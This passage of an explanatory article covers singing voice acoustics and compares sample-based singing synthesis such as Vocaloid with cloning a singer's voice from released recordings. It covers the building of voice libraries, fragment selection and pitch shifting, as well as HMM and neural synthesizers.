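# Voice cloning of singers from existing recordings, and how it differs from sample-based singing synthesis such as Vocaloid

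## The singing voice and two ways to synthesize it

A computer can sing in a particular person's voice in two main ways. In sample-based synthesis, the singer records a long script of syllables in a studio. Software picks fragments out of those recordings, changes their pitch and length, and joins them into songs the singer never sang. Vocaloid, which Yamaha first released in 2004, is the best-known such software, and Hatsune Miku is its best-known voice. In voice cloning, the singer need not record anything new or even know about it. Somebody uses released songs to train or steer a model that reproduces the voice.

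Voice cloning and sample-based synthesis can sound alike, but they store different information about the singer and need different recordings. These differences come from what a sung note consists of.

### Source and filter

The source-filter model, the usual account of the voice, divides it into a source that makes a raw sound and a filter that shapes it. The source is in the larynx, where air from the lungs pushes apart the vocal folds, two bands of muscular tissue. The folds spring back and open again repeatedly, so the air comes through in a rapid series of puffs. According to *Voice Acoustics*, an introduction from the University of New South Wales, the folds typically vibrate more than 100 times a second, which is too fast for muscles to drive directly. The muscles set the tension and position of the folds, and the moving air supplies the energy. The number of vibrations per second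 is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which is measured in hertz (Hz) and heard as pitch. Singing ranges from about 60 Hz to over 1,500 Hz.

The raw sound contains F0 and fainter tones at twice F0, three times F0 and so on, together called the harmonics. Higher harmonics are usually weaker, but how steeply their strength falls depends on how the folds close. In loud singing the folds snap shut and the upper harmonics keep much of their strength, while in a breathy voice the folds never quite close and the upper harmonics are much weaker.

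The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, which is about 15 to 20 centimetres long. It resonates at certain frequencies, and harmonics near those frequencies leave the mouth more strongly. Moving the tongue, jaw or lips changes the shape of the tract and shifts the resonances. If the strength of each harmonic is drawn as a bar, the spectral envelope is a smooth curve over the tops of the bars. Its peaks are called formants, and phoneticians number them from the lowest frequency up as F1, F2, F3 and so on. F0, despite its name, is not a formant.

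Researchers at the university tested this explanation with two 3D-printed vocal tracts, one shaped for the vowel in "had" and the other for the vowel in "heard". They fed an artificial series of puffs into each. The sound at the printed lips had peaks close to the frequencies that each tube amplified most in a separate measurement.

Pitch and vowel are largely separate, so software can move the harmonics to a new note and leave the spectral envelope where it was. Speeding up a recording moves both, which is why the voice sounds like a cartoon chipmunk. The separation is incomplete because the vocal folds and vocal tract influence each other, and on very high notes F0 rises into the region of the resonances. A soprano singing at 1,000 Hz has harmonics only at multiples of 1,000 Hz, too few to trace the envelope well, so her vowels become hard to tell apart.

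### One note, two vowels, two singers

The note A3, the A below middle C, has an F0 of 220 Hz. Its harmonics lie at 220, 440, 660 Hz and so on, in steps of 220 Hz. These frequencies are the same for anyone who sings the note, on any vowel. Listeners hear the pitch mainly from the spacing between harmonics, so the note still sounds like A3 if an engineer filters out the 220 Hz component.

Suppose a man sings a 220 Hz note on "ah", as in "father". In an average male voice, the first two formants of that vowel are near 750 and 940 Hz, so the third and fourth harmonics (660 and 880 Hz) stand out. If he changes to "ee" at the same pitch, the formants move to roughly 240 and 2,400 Hz. The first harmonic and the eleventh (2,420 Hz) are now strong, and most of those between them are weak.

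When a second singer takes over on the same note and vowel, the harmonics stay at the same frequencies, but they pass through a different vocal tract. In the simplest model, the tract is a straight pipe, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, and its lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times its length. At a sound speed of 340 metres per second, a 17-centimetre tract has its first three resonances at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz, and a 15-centimetre tract has them at about 567, 1,700 and 2,833 Hz. On A3, the third resonance of the longer tract strengthens the eleventh harmonic most, while that of the shorter tract strengthens the thirteenth (2,860 Hz). Real vocal tracts are not straight pipes, so the model shows only the direction and rough size of the effect.

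Timbre is the difference that remains between two voices singing the same vowel at the same pitch. *Visual biases from cis and trans judges in evaluation of voices* cites this definition from research that also found higher formants in tenors than in baritones and basses. The first two formants, F1 and F2, mostly determine which vowel a listener hears. Umbert, Bonada and colleagues (2015), in *Expression Control in Singing Voice Synthesis*, connect the third, fourth and fifth with timbre and the identity of the voice. The fourth, for instance, depends on the length of the vocal tract and the dimensions of the larynx, which a singer can do little to change. Consistent with this, *New objective timbre parameters for classification of voice type and fach* reports that raising the third, fourth and fifth formants by 200 Hz each in a synthesizer imitates a higher type of voice.

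### Words, pictures of sound, and vocoders

The words of a song consist of phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another. English has about 44. Vowels carry the tune because singers can hold them. Many consonants have no pitch. "S" and "f" are noise from air forced through a narrow gap, and "p" and "t" include a short silence while the lips or tongue block the air. Umbert and colleagues note that singers start the vowel on the beat and sing any consonant before it just ahead of the beat. A synthesizer that starts the "s" of "sing" on the beat will therefore sound late.

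A spectrogram shows all of this in one picture. Time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and darker areas have more energy. The A3 on "ah" appears as a stack of parallel lines 220 Hz apart, darkest around the third and fourth. An "s" appears as a grey smudge high up, without lines. Vibrato, a regular wobble in pitch, turns the lines into waves. The waves are taller towards the top because the tenth harmonic moves ten times as far as the first.

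Many singing systems produce a spectrogram before they produce any sound. *Synthetic Singers* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the standard arrangement as two stages. An acoustic model predicts a spectrogram, or a similar description, from the notes and words, and a vocoder turns that description into a waveform. (In pop music, "vocoder" also means a robot-voice effect.) A spectrogram records how much energy there is at each frequency but not how the waves line up in time, so the vocoder has to supply that information. Older vocoders calculate it by fixed rules, or rebuild the voice from F0 and the spectral envelope. Current ones are mostly neural networks trained on recordings. Some newer systems skip the intermediate description and generate the waveform directly.

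### What identifies a singer

Fans recognise a singer by pronunciation and manner of performance as well as timbre. Pronunciation depends on accent and on the singer's own habits. For example, the same English vowel has different formant frequencies in American and Australian accents. Manner of performance includes how the singer slides between notes, when the vibrato begins and how wide it is, and whether phrases run ahead of the beat or behind it.

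Some of this is easy to measure. According to Umbert and colleagues, operatic vibrato has a rate of 5.5 to 7.5 cycles per second and varies the pitch by half a semitone to a semitone either side of the note. On A3, half a semitone each way means a range of about 214 to 226 Hz. They also compared a recorded phrase from "Unchain My Heart" with its score. The singer departed from the score by adding ornaments and syncopation, starting notes away from their written places, and growling at the beginning of phrases.

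*Analysis and Detection of Singing Techniques in Repertoires of J-POP Solo Singers* (2022) marks when such techniques occur in 168 well-known Japanese pop songs and shows that their distribution varies by singer. It also shows that timbre and manner can be hard to separate. A rasp that a clean-voiced singer adds for effect can be difficult to distinguish from the ordinary voice of a singer who is always raspy, but the sound counts as manner in the first case and timbre in the second. The same problem arises with breathiness. Dividing a voice into timbre and manner is still useful because it predicts fairly well what a machine will get right.

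Professional impersonators work largely on pronunciation and manner. Stevenage, Singh and Dixey (2023), in *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, describe a Swedish professional who changed pitch, vowel timing and speaking rate to match each target. They played 54 students clips of celebrities and their impersonators. The students made more mistakes than with other voices but did better than chance on every task. In a second experiment, 40 students found it harder to match a person's singing to that person's speech than to match two clips of speech, especially when they did not know the speaker.

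Machines are good at timbre and weaker on manner, roughly the reverse of impersonators. The best evidence is a contest in which research teams process the same recordings and listeners score the results. Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, found no statistically significant difference between five systems and real recordings in how often listeners identified the right singer. On singing style, the top systems scored around 70%, against about 90% for real recordings. Breathy singing, slides and vibrato came out worst, with accuracy of 37.3%, 42.6% and 43.9% across the systems. Violeta and colleagues suspect that these techniques are harder because they involve changes over time, whereas falsetto (48.8%) is mostly a steady timbre.

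That explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only loosely. Pharyngeal singing, a steady technique, scored 44.8%, less than a point above vibrato. The identity result also needs some care, because real recordings of the singer convinced listeners only about 70% of the time, which is not a high bar. The contest also asked teams to change the style of a performance while keeping the singer the same, so a good identity score means that the processing preserved the voice. In the 2023 contest, which tested the harder task of putting a new voice on someone else's performance, the top system reached 65%, compared with 80% for real recordings.

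### Synthesis and conversion

*Deep Learning for Singing Processing* (Gómez, Blaauw and colleagues, 2018) defines singing voice synthesis as mapping a musical score with lyrics to a sung signal, generally by modelling one specific singer. The user supplies notes, durations and words. Everything in the "Unchain My Heart" recording that was missing from its score has to come from the user adjusting curves by hand, from rules, or from a model that has learned how people sing. Several quite different performances of the same song can all be good, so there is no single right answer.

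Singing voice conversion changes a recording of one person's singing so that it sounds like another singer, while keeping the melody and words. The slides, timing and breaths still come from the person who performed the song. Violeta and colleagues describe ordinary conversion as limited to overall timbre and other steady features of the voice, and their contest treats the conversion of style as a separate and harder task. A converted song may therefore have a star's timbre but the performer's phrasing, so the imitation is more convincing if the performer is a good mimic.

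Researchers use the term "synthesis" in different senses. Pan and colleagues, for example, include the transfer of style from one recording to another, and even programs that generate whole songs. The narrower sense is more useful here because the input determines who supplies the performance.

### Scripted and found recordings

The other distinction concerns the corpus, the recordings from which a synthetic voice is made. For a scripted corpus, the singer works through planned material that covers the sounds of the language, at controlled pitches and with an even delivery. Gómez and colleagues explain that sample-based synthesis generally needs specially designed recordings like these, along with a good deal of manual work. Natural songs are unsuitable because the fragments must match closely to sound good when joined. Pitch and timing then usually have to come from outside the corpus. A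 learned model, by contrast, can learn a singer's timbre and melodic habits together from a set of ordinary songs.

Researchers often pay singers to record ordinary songs in a studio without accompaniment, rather than using released recordings, and then mark the notes and phonemes. The resulting corpus lies between the two kinds. Pan and colleagues list several such corpora, including Tohoku Kiritan, which has 50 songs by one singer (3.5 hours), and Opencpop, which has 100 songs (5.3 hours). The largest on their list, GTSinger, has 80.6 hours from 20 singers, but some recent systems have been trained on several thousand hours of singing.

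A found corpus consists of existing recordings, which for a well-known singer are mostly commercial songs. The lyrics were not chosen to cover every sound, and someone has to separate the voice from the instruments. But the corpus is large, and the singer is performing as the public knows them.

The two distinctions are independent, and current research combines them freely. *VocalRender* (2026) is a synthesis system in the strict sense because it generates singing directly from the kind of score a composer writes. *SoulX-Singer* (2026) accepts either a score or a melody, imitates a singer from a reference recording without training on that person, and builds its training data automatically from songs with background music.

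The original, sample-based Vocaloid sings from a score, using fragments of recordings that a singer agreed to make from a script. Since 2022 Yamaha has also sold Vocaloid voices that use machine learning. Most present-day clones of singers start with someone else singing the song. A conversion model trained on the cloned singer's released records then replaces that person's voice with the singer's.

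## How sample-based synthesizers are built

A sample-based synthesizer needs a voice library and an engine. The voice library, which users also call a voicebank, is the labelled set of fragments recorded from one singer. The engine is the software that turns these fragments into a song.

The most detailed account is Bonada Sanjaume's doctoral thesis from Barcelona, *Voice Processing and Synthesis by Performance Sampling and Spectral Models* (2008). Yamaha was its main funder. The thesis describes building a complete singing synthesizer, from choosing the sounds to running a listening test. Yamaha's own account, *VOCALOID* (Kenmochi and Ohshita, 2007), is a shorter conference paper that outlines the commercial product. Much of the thesis research went into Vocaloid, but the thesis describes a laboratory system, so its figures are not Vocaloid's specification.

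According to *Synthesis of the Singing Voice by Performance Sampling and Spectral Models* (Bonada and Serra, 2007), sampling sounds natural because the samples are real sounds, and it works best for keyboards and percussion, where a large enough collection covers most of what a player can do. Singing is harder to sample because a singer keeps shaping a note after it starts, and the voice's resonances change with the word. A violin's body, by comparison, resonates in much the same way each time a player repeats a note. In principle, a singing synthesizer would need a recording of every sound of the language for every note.

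### Choosing the fragments

The basic fragment is the diphone, which runs from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. In "me", one diphone contains the change from "m" to "ee". Such changes are hard to compute, so a diphone keeps them intact and puts the joins in the middles of sounds, which are mostly fairly steady and where listeners are least likely to notice a join. Speech synthesizers often use longer units, but Bonada Sanjaume used diphones to keep the library small and the recording short. He added sustained sounds because singers hold a vowel, an "l" or an "n" much longer than speakers do.

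His worked example is Spanish. He counts allophones, the spoken variants of phonemes, because the hard "d" of *dar* and the softer one of *nada* need separate recordings. European Spanish has 33 allophones, which makes 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible pairs, but many of these never occur. To find the ones that do, he first downloaded 5,000 song lyrics, but these were full of spelling mistakes and foreign words. He switched to a collection of books with more than 300,000 words, including *Moby Dick*, *Peter Pan* and several works by Lorca. Software turned the text into allophones and counted the pairs. The most common pair, "e" followed by "s", made up 2.3% of the total. A list of 521 pairs, about half of the theoretical number, covered about 99.9% of all occurrences.

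English needs more pairs. In *Singing Voice Synthesis Combining Excitation plus Resonance and Sinusoidal plus Residual Models*, Bonada, Celma and colleagues counted the pairs in the lyrics of 76,000 English songs for a 2001 prototype. They found that 71 pairs accounted for half of all occurrences and 785 for 99.9%, but covering every occurrence took 1,129.

Each pair needs recordings at several pitches, because a fragment sounds worse the more the software changes it. Bonada Sanjaume found pitch shifts of up to six semitones in either direction acceptable, so three recorded pitches usually cover a singer's range. The Spanish script uses a normal pitch, one five semitones higher and one four semitones lower. Any note between the highest and lowest of these is at most two semitones from a recording. Shifting the outer recordings by up to six semitones extends the library's range to 21 semitones,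 nearly two octaves.

The singer also performs each pair at two loudness levels, normal and soft, and at two tempos, 90 and 120 syllables a minute. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 settings and 521 × 12 = 6,252 fragments. There are only 13 sustained sounds, so the singer can record each one at more settings, seven pitches and four loudness levels, for a total of 364 recordings. Without pitch shifting, recording the 521 pairs on every semitone of two octaves at four loudness levels would produce about 50,000 fragments.

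Kenmochi and Ohshita report about 2,000 samples per pitch for Vocaloid. The library for their demonstration song covered three pitch ranges, so it had about 6,000 samples. The library in Bonada Sanjaume's thesis has a similar number, 2,084 fragments per pitch, but probably for a different reason. Bonada Sanjaume leaves out rare phoneme pairs and records each of the others four times at every pitch. Kenmochi and Ohshita want all possible combinations in the language, and the 44 phonemes of English make 1,936 pairs. Their 2,000 samples therefore seem more likely to be nearly every pair sung once, though they do not break the number down.

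### The script and the studio session

Bonada Sanjaume preferred real sentences to isolated syllables, though the syllables would also contain all the pairs. A program searched the text for the smallest set of sentences that contained every pair he needed, and the final script has 116 lines. The first, *la señora darling llegó a la ventana* (Mrs Darling came to the window), supplies 26 fragments, counting the changes from and to silence at its ends. Later lines supply fewer and fewer. The word *gracias* is included only for the change from silence to its first sound, and the last line, *futbol match*, only for a "ch" followed by silence.

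Singers understand a sentence faster than a string of nonsense and pronounce it more consistently. They tire of mechanical exercises, so they sang over backing music, which also kept them in tune and in time. The script alternates demanding lines with easier ones because nobody can sing high or loud for hours.

Within a line, the singer holds pitch, loudness and tempo constant. One reason is that consonants themselves alter the voice. When someone sings "aga" on a single note, pitch and loudness both dip at the "g". Bonada Sanjaume calls this phonetic intonation, and synthetic singing is less natural and harder to understand without it. If the singer were also following a melody, it would be difficult to tell how much of a dip came from the "g" and how much from the melody. On a steady note, any change comes mostly from the consonant, and the engine can add it to any melody later.

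The other reason is consistency. Fragments from different sentences, sung perhaps an hour apart, end up next to each other in a finished song. If the singer had grown louder or more emotional in between, the voice would change character in the middle of a word. A released song is unsuitable for both reasons, because its singer follows a tune and varies the delivery on purpose.

The main recordings are sung plainly, with very little expression, so the singer also records some vibratos and several ways of starting, connecting and ending notes. The software stores these as templates, patterns of change that it can later apply to fragments of the main recordings.

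Spanish recordings took three to four hours per singer. English took five to six because it has more combinations to cover. The team split the work into several sessions, since a tired voice changes in quality. A sound engineer ran the equipment while two researchers listened and asked for repeats. The schedule was tight because 116 lines at 12 settings make 1,392 takes, which leaves about ten seconds for each in four hours, before counting the sustained sounds. Bonada and colleagues specified a dry, noiseless recording, which gives the cleanest analysis.

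### Cutting, labelling and correcting

After the session, somebody manually cuts the recordings into sentences and attaches to each a text file with its allophones, pitch, loudness and tempo. A speech recogniser then finds where each sound begins. The script supplies the words, so the recogniser only has to line them up with the audio. Bonada Sanjaume used recognisers trained on speech, which sometimes failed completely on singing. More often, they misplaced a few boundaries slightly. A second program adjusted those boundaries, using rules for each type of sound and measurements such as the change in loudness. A person still had to check that the first alignment was roughly right.

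Software then cuts the sentences into diphones, at steady points where possible. "I should have known" gives 11 diphones, starting with silence into "I" and "I" into "sh", and ending with "n" into silence. For "s" and similar noises, the software cuts where the noise begins, so the engine never has to join two recordings of "s" in the middle of the sound. Each diphone has time marks for its start, its end, and the moment the second sound begins. Further marks show silent gaps and steady stretches, which the engine can shorten or drop in fast singing.

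A program then measures the F0 and harmonic strengths of each fragment and fits a simplified model of the spectral envelope. The model has a smoothly falling curve for the vocal folds and a set of resonances for the vocal tract. It never fits a real voice exactly, so the program also stores the difference between the model and the measured envelope. Storing this difference lets the engine move a formant or change the loudness while keeping the small irregularities of the singer's voice.

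In the last step, a supervisor corrects errors by hand. Bonada Sanjaume's tools flag the most significant ones, so the supervisor need not check every fragment. No tool can repair a wrong note or a mispronounced word, and the team usually discovered these only after the singer had left, so Bonada Sanjaume built a program that runs during the session and compares each take with the same line in an existing, correctly labelled library. A poor match can reveal a mistake while the singer is still there to repeat the line. If the match is good, the program copies the old labels to the new recording. The method needs one finished library for every language, and it makes the script hard to change.

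Yamaha's process was also only partly automatic in 2007. In *歌声合成技術 VOCALOID™と新しい音楽* (2014), Kenmochi (剣持) still described the job as cutting out fragments one by one while looking at the waveform, and added that the quality of the synthesis depends on doing this carefully.

Yamaha licenses its technology and software to companies that develop voice libraries and sell them with Vocaloid, so those companies normally choose and record the singers. The first five libraries were Leon, Lola and Miriam from Zero-G in Britain, and Meiko and Kaito from Crypton Future Media in Japan. PowerFX of Sweden joined them when the second version of Vocaloid came out in 2007, the same year Crypton released Hatsune Miku. By 2014 there were more than 50 voices in Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean and Spanish.

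### Selecting fragments for a lyric

Bonada Sanjaume uses the words "fly me" to illustrate how his engine works. The user enters a loud A flat for "fly" and a quiet G, a semitone lower, for "me". The first note has a soft attack, the second has vibrato and a long release, and the two are connected smoothly. Software converts the words into phonemes; Vocaloid looks them up in a pronunciation dictionary. The phrase needs seven fragments: silence to "f", "f" to "l", "l" to the vowel of "fly", that vowel to "m", "m" to "ee", a sustained "ee", and "ee" to silence.

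The engine must also time these fragments. Singers put the vowel on the beat, so the "f" and the "l" have to sound before the first note starts, and the "m" of "me" takes up the end of the note for "fly". The engine therefore has to start singing a note before its start time, which Kenmochi's 2014 article calls the hardest part of the implementation. Yamaha's editor solves this by sending each note early, for example 500 milliseconds before it is due, and the engine uses that time to fit in the consonants.

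Now it has to choose. With 12 recordings of each pair and 28 of each sustained sound, there are about 84 million ways to assemble "fly me". In general, the more the engine alters a fragment, the more artificial it sounds, so the best sequence is the one that needs the least alteration. Bonada Sanjaume measures this with a cost function. In simplified notation, the cost of a sequence is the sum, over all its fragments, of

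w₁ × pitch change + w₂ × loudness change + w₃ × duration change + w₄ × pitch mismatch at the join + w₅ × loudness mismatch at the join

The first three terms measure how far the recorded fragment is from what the score specifies, and the last two measure how much correction it needs to connect with its neighbour. The weights, w₁ to w₅, set the relative importance of each kind of change. He found their values by experiment.

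The join terms can change which recordings the engine chooses. Suppose the A flat on "fly" lies two semitones below the library's upper pitch and three above its middle pitch, while the G on "me" lies three below the upper and two above the middle. If each semitone of shift adds a penalty of one point, the lowest-penalty choice for each note on its own is the upper recording for "fly" and the middle recording for "me", for a total of 2 + 2 = 4. Using the upper recording for both gives 2 + 3 = 5. But if switching recordings produces a mismatch with a penalty of more than one point, the engine does better to use the upper recording for both.

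Ideally the engine would compare sequences for the whole song, but Bonada Sanjaume's implementation covers only two successive notes at a time, because longer stretches took more computing and improved the result very little. In live use, the engine doesn't receive notes far in advance anyway.

### Changing the pitch

A selected fragment is rarely at the right pitch. Suppose the library holds a vowel at 220 Hz and the song needs it at 330 Hz. The engine splits the sound into short overlapping frames, calculates a spectrum for each, and divides the spectrum into regions, one around each harmonic. It then shifts each region to its new frequency, so the harmonic at 220 Hz moves to 330 Hz and the one at 440 Hz moves to 660 Hz. Each region keeps its shape, so the fine detail around the harmonic moves with it. The engine then adjusts the strength of each harmonic to fit the singer's spectral envelope,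 which preserves the vowel and the timbre.

Moving the harmonics misaligns the waves in neighbouring frames. Each harmonic is a wave, and its phase is the point it has reached in its cycle. If frames start 5 milliseconds apart (an illustrative value), a 220 Hz wave completes 1.1 cycles between one frame and the next, while a 330 Hz wave completes 1.65. A frame moved from 220 Hz to 330 Hz without further changes keeps the phase of the 220 Hz wave, so it starts 0.55 of a cycle behind where it should. Because this is about half a cycle, neighbouring frames would largely cancel each other where they overlap.

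Kenmochi and Ohshita correct this by adding to the phase of each harmonic

Δφ = 2π · f0 · (i + 1) · (T − 1) · Δt

Here f0 is the recorded fundamental frequency, T is the new pitch divided by the old one, Δt is the frame length and i is the number of the harmonic, counted from zero. In the example, T is 330/220 = 1.5. For the first harmonic, the correction is 2π × 220 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 3.46 radians, which is the missing 0.55 of a cycle. For the second it is 6.91 radians, or 1.1 cycles, which is equivalent to a tenth of a cycle because whole cycles make no difference. For the third it is 10.37 radians, or 1.65 cycles. The correction accumulates from frame to frame, so it is twice as large in the next one. The formula assumes the harmonics are exact multiples of f0, which is nearly true of a steady voice.

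Bonada Sanjaume discusses a weakness of the simple version. Each region contains breath noise as well as a harmonic, and the noise moves with the harmonic, so a large upward shift makes the breath sound cartoonish. A better method, which he takes from earlier work on pitch shifting, builds each new harmonic from the old one nearest in frequency. In the example, the new second harmonic, at 660 Hz, can come from the old third harmonic, which was already at that frequency.

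This method can still produce audible noise when the nearest original harmonic is very weak, because raising it to the required strength also amplifies its noise. In that case, Bonada Sanjaume's engine uses a neighbouring harmonic that is at least 15 decibels stronger, which nearly removed the artefacts in one of his examples.

A move from 220 to 330 Hz is seven semitones, one more than he considers acceptable. A well-made library should have a closer recording.

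### Joining the fragments

Two fragments never match perfectly, even at the right pitch. The singer's "ee" after "m" differs slightly from their "ee" before silence, so simply pasting them together would produce an audible break.

Vocaloid smooths the change in timbre between fragments in two ways, according to Kenmochi's 2014 article. When there is little time, it blends the timbre of one fragment into that of the next. For a held vowel, it extends the timbre at the end of the first fragment and shifts it gradually to that of the next as the note finishes. The 2007 paper uses the word "set" as an example. The recorded "s" to "e" and "e" to "t" each contain a piece of the vowel, and the engine calculates the envelope of the held "e" by moving step by step from one piece to the other, which in theory leaves no gap in timbre.

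At each join, the thesis engine measures the gaps in pitch and in each formant separately, and spreads each correction over the surrounding frames. Pitch needs correcting because the engine calculates each shift from the note written in the script rather than the note actually sung. This preserves the natural dips around consonants, but the two sides of a join seldom meet at exactly the same pitch.

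Fading between two fragments briefly blurs their timbre if a formant is at 700 Hz in one and 760 Hz in the next. Bonada Sanjaume instead stretches one spectral envelope along the frequency axis until its formants line up with those of the other, then interpolates between the two. Some breaks remain audible, notably when a breathy fragment meets a clear one.

### Where the expression comes from

On its own, the thesis synthesizer adds only a little of the expression that a score leaves out. For a note of ordinary length, it picks three random points near the written pitch, with a typical deviation of a fifth of a semitone, and draws a smooth curve through them. Because the points are random, several synthetic voices singing the same part sound like separate people. A user who wants the same performance every time can fix the random sequence.

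The user controls the rest, deciding when each note starts and how loud it is, drawing control curves, and picking from the recorded templates. A vibrato template, for example, stores how the singer's pitch and tone moved during a real vibrato, and the user chooses where to apply it. The engine adds that movement to a steady fragment, and the harmonics grow stronger and weaker as they move past the formants, just as in a real voice.

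*Singing Information Processing* (Goto, 2014) describes VocaListener, a Japanese research system that lets the user sing the expression instead of drawing it. The user supplies the lyrics and a recording of somebody singing the song. The program estimates the notes, sets Vocaloid's pitch and loudness controls, synthesizes the song and compares the result with the recording. It adjusts the controls and repeats the process until the two are close. The user can then switch to another voice library to give the same performance a different timbre.

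The first VocaListener does not copy changes in timbre, such as a voice becoming darker towards the end of a phrase, so Goto and his colleagues developed VocaListener2 to do this. It synthesizes the song in several voices with identical pitch, loudness and words, so that the versions differ only in timbre. It then arranges these versions in a space of timbres, plots the guide singer's changes as a path through that space, and uses the path to control the new voice.

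In both versions of VocaListener, a human supplies the performance, as in singing voice conversion, but the voice still comes from a library of scripted recordings.

### A listening test from 2008

A group of musicians found the 2001 prototype from Barcelona more natural and intelligible than VocalWriter, a commercial synthesizer of the time, but they noticed that its timbre was uneven. Bonada and colleagues also reported smeared "p" and "t" sounds and artefacts in voiced consonants.

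Bonada Sanjaume ran a larger test for his thesis. Fifty people listened to 24 excerpts with backing music, each played twice, and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as expressiveness and naturalness. They also said whether they thought the voice was synthetic. The first two excerpts were only for getting used to the scale. The rest were recordings of real singers, excerpts from the thesis synthesizer, two Vocaloid songs made by users, and examples from other systems. The table gives approximate average ratings.

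| Excerpts | Expressive | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Real adult singers | about 4 or higher | above 4 |
| Thesis synthesizer, best excerpt | above 3.5 | just below 4 |
| Thesis synthesizer, basic expression | about 3 | about 2.5 |
| Vocaloid | just below 3 | about 2.5 |
| Other synthesizers, apart from two opera excerpts | about 2.5 | about 1.5 |

The most convincing excerpt was a man's voice singing a Spanish song, *Ansiedad*. Of the 50 listeners, 34% took it for a real singer, 26% were unsure and 40% recognised it as synthetic. The next most convincing was a well-known 1980s synthesis of the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute*, which 30% thought was real. It has only a single vowel and took a lot of manual adjustment, whereas *Ansiedad* has words and needed one day's work on the score. Some listeners could still tell from the pronunciation that *Ansiedad* was synthetic. Almost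 all the listeners with little or no Spanish believed it was a real singer, but about half of those who knew the language well did not.

The thesis excerpts with only basic expression were rated about as natural as Vocaloid, so hours spent on the score seem to have mattered at least as much as the engine. The comparison with Vocaloid is rough because both Vocaloid songs were in Japanese, which none of the listeners understood, and one took its expression from VocaListener. That song was among the more convincing synthetic excerpts. Listeners generally thought Vocaloid sounded less synthetic than the older systems, several of which no listener mistook for a real singer.

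Bonada Sanjaume also tested whether the synthetic voice kept the identity of its source. Listeners heard the synthetic *Ansiedad*, then a recording of the man whose voice was in the library, and had to answer whether it was the same singer. The average answer lay between "not sure" and "yes". When they heard a different man, most answered that the singer had changed. With a woman's voice, the average answer to the same-singer question was only slightly above "not sure". A library of a few thousand scripted fragments could therefore reproduce a recognisable voice, though not reliably.

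The listeners did not represent the general public. About half were master's students, and most of the others were researchers in the group where Bonada Sanjaume worked, so some may have already known the laboratory's voices. The results also concern Vocaloid as it was in 2008, before neural synthesizers that learn a voice from a corpus.

Bonada Sanjaume found his own model of timbre unrealistic and suggested replacing it with one that learned from the singer's recordings, perhaps a neural network. He also imagined making a voice library from a few songs by an artist, "alive or not", without a script or studio session.

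## Synthesizers that learn a voice from a corpus

A learned synthesizer is trained on a corpus of a singer's recordings. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until they turn the score and lyrics of each song into something close to what the singer sang. These numbers are the voice model, and the synthesizer no longer needs the recordings once it has them. For a new song, it computes all of the sound instead of choosing, shifting and joining recorded fragments.

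### Hidden Markov models

Before neural networks took over, researchers used statistical models to learn a voice from a corpus. In *An HMM-based singing voice synthesis system* (2006), Saino, Zen and colleagues borrowed the hidden Markov model (HMM) from speech synthesis. An HMM represents a phoneme as a short chain of states, five of them in later systems from the same line of research. Each state stores the average and spread of measurements of the sound, such as F0 and the spectral envelope, and of the time the singer stays in that state. The states are called "hidden" because the program has to infer them from the measurements.

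An "a" on a long high note differs from an "a" on a short low one, so each context needs its own version of the model. Meissner and Peharz (2008), in *Synthesis of Singing*, list the context used in Saino's system: the phoneme, the pitch and length of the note, its position in the bar, and the same facts about the neighbours on either side. Most combinations never appear in a corpus, so a decision tree sorts contexts with yes-or-no questions (is the next sound a vowel? is the note longer than a beat?) and pools the statistics of contexts that give the same answers.

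Words, pitch and rhythm therefore all feed one model, which produces the envelope, the F0 and the durations together. Saino and colleagues also modelled the time lag between the written start of a note and the moment the singer starts it. When 14 people listened to 15 synthesized phrases, the time lags made a substantial difference to the quality. Listeners also recognised characteristics of the singer, an amateur, including a tendency to sing slightly flat.

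An HMM needs little data because it stores statistics instead of waveforms. For *HMM-Based Singing Voice Synthesis and Its Application to Japanese and English* (2014), Nakamura, Oura and colleagues trained models on 8, 15 and 30 minutes of songs sung by one bilingual student. Ten listeners found the singing more natural in both languages as the data increased. Singing 30 minutes of ordinary songs is far less work than recording a script of 1,392 takes.

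The output had no audible joins, but it was dull because the model averaged many recordings. Suppose a formant peaks at 700 Hz in one recording of a vowel and at 760 Hz in another, and each peak is 10 decibels above the level at the other frequency in the same recording. The average of the two envelopes is equally strong at both frequencies, 5 decibels below the original peaks. Averaging hundreds of recordings flattens the formants into low, wide humps. Researchers call this over-smoothing, and Gómez and colleagues attribute it to the model, which describes each phoneme with a few states whose statistics stay constant. A fragment library avoids the problem because each fragment comes from a single real performance.

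HMMs also did badly on notes that were rare in the corpus. In *HMM-based singing voice synthesis system using pitch-shifted pseudo training data*, Mase, Oura and colleagues (2010) proposed adding pitch-shifted copies of the recordings to the training data.

### From score to sound in a neural synthesizer

Sinsy, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, began as an HMM system that anybody could use on the web. *Sinsy* (Hono, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that replaces the HMMs with separate neural networks for timing, sound and waveform, which makes each stage easy to examine. Its corpus is 70 minutes of one woman singing 70 Japanese children's songs, 60 of which were used for training.

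A program converts the notes and lyrics into 824 numbers for each position in the song. Of these, 734 encode yes-or-no answers, such as whether the current phoneme is an "s", and 90 are quantities, such as the number of phonemes in the syllable.

**A network predicts timing.** It first estimates how early or late the singer would start each note, measured at the vowel. If one vowel starts 20 milliseconds early and the next 10 milliseconds late, a written length of 500 milliseconds grows to 530. A second network estimates how long each phoneme would naturally last, with a variance. The program then stretches the phonemes to fill the available time according to

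d = μ + ρσ²

Here μ is the expected duration of a phoneme, σ² its variance, and ρ the missing time divided by the sum of the variances. Suppose the 530 milliseconds must hold an "s" with an expected duration of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10, and an "a" with an expected duration of 280 and a standard deviation of 70. The missing 150 milliseconds divided by 5,000 gives ρ = 0.03, so the "s" grows by 3 milliseconds and the "a" by 147. Stretching both in proportion would have lengthened the "s" to about 139 milliseconds, which would sound like a hiss. The variances capture the way singers lengthen vowels and leave consonants nearly unchanged.

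**A network predicts pitch and timbre.** For each 5-millisecond frame, the acoustic model outputs 50 numbers for the spectral envelope, 25 for the noise in the voice, the F0, the vibrato, and whether the vocal folds are vibrating. Many other systems, including *SoulX-Singer*, predict a spectrogram instead.

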